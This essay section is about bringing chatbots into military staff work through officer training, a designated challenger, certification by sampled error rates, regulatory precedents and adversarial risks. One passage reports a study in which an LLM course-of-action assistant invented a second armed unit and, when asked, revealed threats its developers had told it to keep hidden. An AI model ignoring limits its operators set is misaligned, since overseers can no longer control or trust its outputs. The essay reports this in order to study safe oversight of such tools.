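A headquarters could instead teach officers how language models work in general. That knowledge stays useful longer than a list of one model's errors, and it gives people who know nothing about AI a reason to try it. It may also help commanders ask better questions about a plan they didn't write. Augier and Porchia argue in *AI in Military Education* that officers who hand their analysis to AI may never learn to deal with ambiguity, so instructors should bring AI into the classroom and teach officers to use it while still thinking for themselves.

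The evidence that general knowledge of AI reduces wrong reliance is weak. Such knowledge didn't predict the cadets' or civilians' errors, and the French pupils' ratings of their own understanding were unrelated to their scores. In Horowitz and Kahn's earlier analysis of the full 2022 survey, people with a little knowledge of AI were more prone to automation bias than people with almost none or with a lot. A very basic course could therefore make beginners more prone to this bias by moving them from almost no knowledge to a little, though the survey compared different people and didn't follow anyone through a course.

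Basic education therefore seems useful for purposes such as protecting secrets and helping reluctant users start, but it would be a mistake to count it as reliance training.

### An officer whose job is to disagree

A headquarters can also give one person the formal job of challenging the machine's output. Militaries already use "red teams" to challenge human plans. A red team attacks its own side's plan as an enemy or a sceptic would. After the Chilcot inquiry into the Iraq war criticised groupthink, the British defence ministry published a handbook in 2018 that explains how to make a "reasonable challenge" to a decision.

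Giving a junior officer the job of raising doubts has an advantage over relying on individual vigilance, because the officer no longer needs courage to object. A captain might otherwise keep quiet about his doubts when the colonel likes a plan, but with this job he looks negligent if he raises none. The Navy did something similar with AEGIS when it gave several sailors the task of identifying each aircraft.

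For staff work, the executive officer could assign someone to challenge each important product. The challenger would start from the division's order instead of the chatbot's draft and write down the plan's assumptions.

Challenging an assumption can be useful even if nobody can settle who is right. In the war game with the three companies, the staff's doubts didn't establish whether 75% was correct, but the reruns showed that the friendly force might fall to 55% if its aircraft and artillery achieved little. A commander would want to know that before ordering the attack. Such challenges are one of the few checks available for predictions about the enemy.

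The challenger role takes an officer away from other work, and a challenger who finds nothing wrong for weeks will lose vigilance like anyone else. A commander can ignore a challenger who sits too far from the planning, but one who sits among the planners may come to share their assumptions. No one has yet tested the arrangement in a headquarters that uses a chatbot. The Marine students turned to each other instead of the model, which suggests that officers will question one another without being told to, at least while they still have colleagues who have done the work themselves.

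## Can a language model for staff work be given limits and error rates of its own?

A headquarters could try to recreate the four conditions for its own chatbot and then train officers much as airlines train pilots. It would choose tasks, test the chatbot on them and publish the results inside the organisation. The proposal has five parts, illustrated here with the fuel estimates that convoy planners need.

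| Part | What it replaces | For fuel estimates |
|---|---|---|
| List of permitted tasks | Stated use and narrow scope | Fuel for road convoys of up to 100 trucks, worked out from a written order |
| Frozen model version | The fixed design of a certified machine | The supplier keeps one version running until the staff has tested the next |
| Test set from the staff's own products | The evidence a maker gives a regulator | 300 past convoys, with the fuel worked out by hand |
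| Published error rates | Performance figures | The share of estimates that were more than 10% out |
| Log of failures | Catalogued failure modes | "Left out the return journey", with the order that caused it |

The staff has to define an error before the test starts, because afterwards it will be tempted to excuse an estimate that was off by 12%. Old staff products also contain mistakes, so somebody must work out the correct answers again instead of copying them.

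### What 300 checks can show

Suppose officers check 300 of a chatbot's fuel estimates and find no errors. The true error rate may still be above zero. If the chatbot gets a share *p* of all estimates wrong, the chance of 300 right answers in a row is (1 − *p*)^300, which is about 5% when *p* is 1%. The staff can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%.

Under the statisticians' rule of three, the upper limit on the error rate after *n* checks with no errors is roughly 3 ÷ *n*. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

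| Outputs checked | Errors found | Plausible true error rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | up to about 10% |
| 100 | 0 | up to about 3% |
| 300 | 0 | up to about 1% |
| 3,000 | 0 | up to about 0.1% |
| 100 | 5 | about 2% to 11% |
| 1,000 | 50 | about 4% to 7% |

A busy staff might manage about 100 checks, as in the row with five errors. If an instructor reports "5%" from that test, the chatbot's true error rate could be one in 50 estimates or one in nine.

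Good chatbots often fail a test that allows no errors. One that makes a mistake in every 500 estimates has only a 55% chance of completing a 300-estimate test without one. To allow one error and still claim an error rate below 1%, the staff needs to check about 475 estimates and plan the longer test from the start. A headquarters that repeats the 300-estimate test until the chatbot passes will eventually approve a bad one. A chatbot with a true error rate of 1% has an even chance of passing at least once in 14 attempts.

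Testing 300 outputs for each of 20 task types means 6,000 checks for every new version of the model. At ten minutes a check, that is 1,000 hours, or a full week for 25 officers. If the supplier releases four versions a year, testing takes up about two full-time posts. A spreadsheet can compare fuel totals with the right answers in seconds, but a person has to read summaries and lists of constraints, so the actual time depends on how many of the 20 tasks a computer can check.

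Some products are too rare to test this way. The brigade at Fort Polk wrote three full operations orders with AI tools during its exercise, so it would need 100 such exercises to produce 300. Error rates will be easier to measure for routine products than for the ones a commander worries about most.

### What the figures assume

The rule of three assumes that the errors are independent. Suppose the staff gets its 300 outputs by asking ten questions about each of 30 orders, and a chatbot that misreads an order gets all ten wrong. The staff has then run only 30 independent tests, and the upper limit is 10% instead of 1%. Running one prompt 300 times is worse, because it measures only how much the answer to that prompt varies.

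It also assumes that whoever checks the outputs notices every error. If they catch only half, finding no errors in 300 outputs puts the limit at about 2%.

Most seriously, the figures apply to future work only if it resembles the tested work. A model's results on convoys from exercises in Louisiana are a poor guide to how well it will plan moving fuel between islands by barge. *Approach Towards Semi-Automated Certification for Low Criticality ML-Enabled Airborne Applications* (Sridhar, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) reports this problem in a much narrower system, software that recognises military and civilian vehicles from surveillance aircraft, on which the researchers tried out a certification process. Monitoring after the certification steps showed that the software was encountering vehicles and conditions not represented in the original data.

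One assurance process scores systems out of 100 on their data, testing, documentation and so on, and counts 80 to 90 as "strong assurance". An instructor couldn't use such a score to tell trainees how often the software mistakes a bus for a troop carrier.

### Changing the software without starting again

Freezing a model keeps its test results valid, but staff are left using an ageing model while better ones appear. The FDA has faced the same problem with medical software that makers want to improve after approval, and has begun to let them agree the changes with it in advance.

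One such rule, 21 CFR 892.2055, appeared in the Federal Register on 17 June 2026. It covers software that uses machine learning to take measurements from medical images, for example by outlining an organ (eCFR, *Radiological machine learning-based quantitative imaging software with predetermined change control plan*). The maker must document the changes it plans, how it will develop and test each one, the performance the changed software must reach, and what could go wrong. The maker must also test the software on data it did not use for training and, as with diagnostic software, measure performance separately for important groups of patients.

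The label then has to state that the device has a change plan. It must also describe the changes made so far and the software's current performance, give a version history, and explain how users will learn about further changes. A radiologist who learned to use the software in March can therefore find out that it is a different version in September, and whether its performance figures have changed.

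A headquarters could copy most of this. Its plan might allow a new model version for fuel estimates once that version makes no errors on 300 convoys that nobody has used to adjust the prompts. The old version would stay in service until then. When the new one replaced it, every user would get a notice with the new error figure and any new entries in the failure log.

Unlike the maker of a medical device, which decides what to change in its own software, a headquarters rents its model. Its contract would therefore have to require notice of changes and continued access to the old version. That is possible in principle, as the unchanging version of Donovan at the Army War College showed.

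### Where regulators stood in 2026

There is no finished method to borrow for language models. The FDA has authorised about 1,450 devices that use AI, but apparently none that use generative AI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. In March 2026 the agency gave a "breakthrough" designation to RecovryAI's generative AI application for patients.

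The FDA published a discussion paper on regulating generative AI devices in August. Regulators have relied on testing a representative sample of inputs and outputs, but *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) quotes the agency as saying that the range for generative AI "may be too large for such testing to be practical". The FDA is considering an approach closer to how hospitals assess doctors, with benchmark tests followed by confirmation in clinical use. It would evaluate the finished product that users see, not just the underlying model.

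Testing the finished product makes sense for staff tools too. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* points out that such a product can change through its prompts, its guardrails or the way it looks up documents, even if the model stays the same. Freezing the model version would not prevent those changes.

The agency also asked whether model suppliers should be able to give it confidential information about their models, according to Applied Clinical Trials (2026). A device maker could refer to that information but would still have to show that its own product was safe. A headquarters that rents a model is in roughly the same position and can't pass the testing on to the supplier.

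None of this is policy yet, because the FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* is for discussion only and is not draft guidance. RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the paper drew more than 500 comments with widely differing advice. The blog Yesil Science reported in September, in *FDA bypasses authorization for generative AI devices* (2026), that the government was letting medical AI reach patients before its makers had proved it safe. One blog post is thin evidence, but if the report is right, some doctors will soon be in the same position as staff officers.

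Aviation regulators have gone further, mainly by limiting which uses of machine learning they will accept first. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, compare the FAA with the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). At first, EASA will accept only models trained in advance on labelled examples, and none in parts whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic. The FAA will begin with models that don't change after installation and with jobs where a mistake does little harm.

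Its test case is a small neural network from Collins Aerospace that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot, who can ignore the recommendation. Collins described the conditions in which the network would work, the data behind it and its test results, and the FAA agreed on how that evidence could meet the existing rules. Even for this modest function, ordinary software tests were of little use. Engineers normally check that their tests exercise every part of the code, but a single input exercises every neuron in a network, so one test would achieve 100% coverage.

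Industry committees have been writing a common standard for machine learning in aircraft, ED-324, since 2019. Slides from SAE International (2025) gave June 2026 as the target date, but the European standards body EUROCAE (2026) still listed it as under development in its annual report that month. EASA's proposed rules of November 2025 leave generative AI for later, according to Unmanned Airspace.

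The most useful idea for a headquarters comes from a paper that EASA (2026) prepared for a September conference, about AI tools that aviation organisations use in their work. A tool may not need formal approval if people fully and independently verify its output. If they rely on the output without doing so, the tool needs approval at a level that matches the risk.

This principle removes much of the testing that staff work would otherwise need. A staff that always checks a chatbot's list of constraints against the order can use the list safely without knowing the error rate. It needs an error rate only for products that it plans to stop checking in full. For a product that the staff makes often, officers can estimate the rate by checking the first 300 real outputs and recording the results, which takes little more work than the checking they should be doing anyway. After a model update, they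 would go back to full checking until they had another 300 results.

### A certificate based on sampling

Levy and Perl proposed a more ambitious scheme in April 2026. Before anyone tests an AI system, a public authority would set the highest acceptable failure rate and the range of disturbances the system must cope with, such as glare on a camera lens. They compare this to setting a speed limit, which accepts some accidents in return for faster travel. A tester would then measure whether the system stays within the permitted failure rate, without examining its internal workings.

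The measuring method, RoMA, starts with an input that the system handles correctly. The tester makes many slightly altered copies and records the system's highest confidence in any wrong answer for each one. If those scores follow a bell curve, the tester can calculate how often the system would choose a wrong answer. A companion method, gRoMA, repeats this for many inputs of one kind, averages the results and adds a margin of error.

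gRoMA is a sensible way to measure whether small disturbances cause errors in a neural network that recognises pedestrians. It fits staff work badly because the tester needs a numerical score for each possible answer, and an officer at a chat window gets only text. More importantly, gRoMA uses only inputs that the system already handles correctly. If a chatbot always leaves the return journey out of a certain kind of order, the sample excludes those orders and the certificate does not cover them.

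Levy and Perl acknowledge that the method has trouble with language models. When testers imitate typing errors, the scores often don't follow a bell curve, and the formal guarantee no longer holds. The estimate can still be close, as in one test where it was 94.44% and the true figure was 94.61%. Levy and Perl also exclude deliberate attacks and inputs from outside the agreed range.

A small margin of error also requires many samples. gRoMA uses Hoeffding's inequality, which makes almost no assumptions about the data and which Levy and Perl call notoriously conservative. Getting the margin down to one percentage point with 95% confidence takes about 15,000 samples. Their worked example is a car's emergency braking system with a permitted failure rate of one in a billion. Getting the margin that low with 99% confidence would take about two quintillion samples. They present the example as a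 proof of concept and did not certify a real braking system.

Their practice of setting limits before testing is still worth copying. A commander could decide that a model's fuel estimates for an ammunition convoy may be wrong up to 1% of the time and its seating plans up to 10%, and the staff would then test the model against those limits. Without limits set in advance, people tend to accept whatever error rate the chatbot showed in testing.

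### Confidence labels on each answer

A confidence label on each answer could help an officer decide which estimates to doubt, provided the labels mean something.

In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. People answered each puzzle alone, then saw a suggestion they believed came from an AI system, labelled as high, medium or low confidence, and could change their answer. The researchers had written the suggestions, and 10 of the 20 were right. On eight puzzles the label matched the suggestion, with high confidence for a right answer or low confidence for a wrong one. On seven the label was reversed, and on five it was medium.

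People's accuracy rose by 20 percentage points over their first answers (95% confidence interval 18 to 23) when the confidence labels matched whether the answers were right, and by 2 points (0 to 4) when the labels were reversed. People tended to follow wrong answers marked as confident and to reject right answers marked as doubtful. Nobody had told them whether the labels were reliable.

The size of the difference is uncertain, because everybody saw the same puzzles in the same order and some of the gap may come from the puzzles. The researchers also made the first three suggestions right and correctly labelled, to avoid putting people off. The eight matching puzzles may therefore have included more right answers than the other seven, which would raise the gain regardless of the labels. The direction is still easy to believe, because a label that is often backwards gives people a reason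 to make the wrong choice.

A headquarters can check a chatbot's confidence labels with the same 300 outputs. Suppose the chatbot marks 200 estimates as high confidence and 100 as low, and 22 of the 300 are wrong. If 2 of the errors are among the 200 and 20 are among the 100, the labels are useful because officers can concentrate on the low-confidence estimates. If 15 are among the 200 and 7 are among the 100, the error rate is about 7% in both groups, and the staff should hide the labels. Publishing only the overall error rate, which is the same in both cases, would hide this difference. The staff would have to repeat the check after each update because the error rate for each label may change.

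### A course-of-action assistant

Price, Coutino and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating an LLM-based Course-of-Action-Analysis assistant for simulated tactical decision-making*, built an assistant that is close to a bounded tool. Its one job was to help a person protect a simulated secure site from intruders, attacks and accidents by sending a drone, a patrol boat, a guard, an armed unit or an emergency vehicle. Most of the researchers work for the simulation company CAE, and one works for the British defence ministry's laboratory.

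The assistant combined three OpenAI models. One wrote a plan for the whole scenario at the start, using American Army manuals, a list of units and a set of rules. Another suggested a next step each time the situation changed, and a third answered questions. Ten CAE employees without military experience each did four sessions, two with the assistant and two without, facing either 5 or 14 threats.

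| | Without the assistant | With the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Threats investigated, out of 5 | 100% | 96% |
| Threats investigated, out of 14 | 83.6% | 67.1% |
| Threats resolved, out of 5 | 80.0% | 76.0% |
| Threats resolved, out of 14 | 42.1% | 41.4% |

Only the drop from 83.6% to 67.1% was statistically significant. Eye-tracking showed that people spent about a fifth of their time looking at the assistant's text and about a quarter less time than before watching the simulation, which may explain the drop.

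The assistant also did not stay within its limits. The list it had received contained one armed unit, but it told a participant who asked that there were more. It placed the main entrance on the north side of the site, where there was water. The developers had instructed it not to reveal threats that hadn't appeared yet, but it sometimes did when asked.

This result is the most instructive one for the proposal because it shows that a language model may not follow limits that exist only as instructions. An ordinary program could have compared every suggestion with the list of units and blocked the one that mentioned a second armed unit. Price and colleagues recommend checks of this kind against the scenario's rules, doctrine and unit positions.

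The researchers read the logs and judged most of the assistant's suggestions credible, but did not measure how often the suggestions were right. Credibility is a weaker standard, because a credible suggestion can still be wrong. An error rate alone would have misled them anyway, because people using the assistant also investigated fewer threats, which an error rate does not measure. Tests of a staff tool therefore need to include officers using it, just as tests of diagnostic software need to include radiologists.

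The study was small, and its novices may have needed less help than it appeared, because the right response to most threats was to send a unit and leave it there. The models are also old now. A stronger model would probably invent fewer units, but somebody would still have to read its text during an attack.

### Losing the breadth

Headquarters adopted chatbots because they accept almost any request, so limiting one to 20 tested jobs removes most of its appeal. An officer who urgently needs some other job done won't wait for the 300 checks needed to test it.

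The staff could keep the general chatbot and still attach error rates to the few products officers request most often, which the portal's records would identify. Everything else would carry a plain notice that nobody has tested it. Uses such as generating awkward questions need no error rate.

The notices could lead officers to trust the chatbot too much. The West Point cadets gave more weight to advice from a system described as extensively tested, and officers may assume that a low error rate on fuel estimates applies to everything the chatbot does. Exercises would have to include requests just outside the listed tasks, as simulator sessions include a crosswind just above the limit.

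Users will certainly give the model tasks outside the tested list. Suppose 90% of requests are for tested tasks with a 1% error rate and 10% are for untested tasks with a 40% error rate. Of every 1,000 answers, 9 will be errors on tested tasks and 40 will be errors on untested ones, so the overall error rate is 4.9%, almost five times the published 1%. An officer could quote the published rate in good faith even if most of the staff section's errors came from untested tasks.

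Software can help enforce the list. If a form accepts only an order, a truck type and a route, an officer can't go on to ask it about the enemy, as they could in a conversation. But GenAI.mil's general chat window would still be available, and an officer in a hurry will use whichever is quicker. So the form has to be at least as convenient as the chat window, or officers will mostly ignore the list.

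### When there is no agreed answer

Counting the errors in a set of courses of action requires agreement on what makes one wrong. The staff can partly avoid this problem by assessing the parts of the product separately. Distances, unit names, supply totals and control measures all have right answers, so each could have its own error rate.

The error rates for a plan's parts don't measure whether the plan is any good. A plan could get all 40 of its checkable facts right and still send the main attack into a swamp. A commander who sees a low error rate on the cover page may take it as approval of the whole plan.

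Instructors at a staff college could compare plans instead of marking them right or wrong. They would read pairs of plans for the same problem, one by officers and one by the chatbot, and pick the better one without knowing which was which. This resembles the FDA's idea of assessing generative AI as hospitals assess doctors. It would take a lot of reading, though. If the instructors preferred the chatbot's plan in 60 of 100 pairs, the true share could be anywhere from about 50% to 70%, which barely rules out no preference. Even a clear preference would show only which plans instructors like, because none of the plans would have been tested in combat.

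Disagreement between graders also limits what a test can show. If two qualified officers disagree about 10% of summaries, a published error rate of 1% depends mostly on which officer marked them.

### An enemy who chooses the conditions

Aviation engineers calculate failure rates on the assumption that faults are accidental. An enemy, unlike the wind, would look for the conditions in which a system performs worst. A chatbot that misreads one intelligence report in 100 may misread every report of a certain kind, and an enemy who finds out which kind can arrange for the staff to receive many of them. The tested rate is an average across all reports, so it doesn't predict how often the chatbot will misread that kind.

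An enemy can also make the test set out of date without touching the software, by destroying the bridges and fuel points that the old convoys used. An attacker who obtained the failure log, which an instructor needs for drills, would learn where the model fails, so a headquarters would have to protect the log like any other list of its own weaknesses.

These dangers are greatest for products that depend on information about the enemy. Fuel consumption, truck numbers and the text of the division's order come from the officer's own side, so the enemy has fewer ways to shape them. A headquarters could therefore publish error rates only for tasks that use nothing but such material. It could then teach officers that the rates no longer apply once the chatbot uses anything the enemy could have written or staged, a limit nearly as easy to apply as a crosswind figure.
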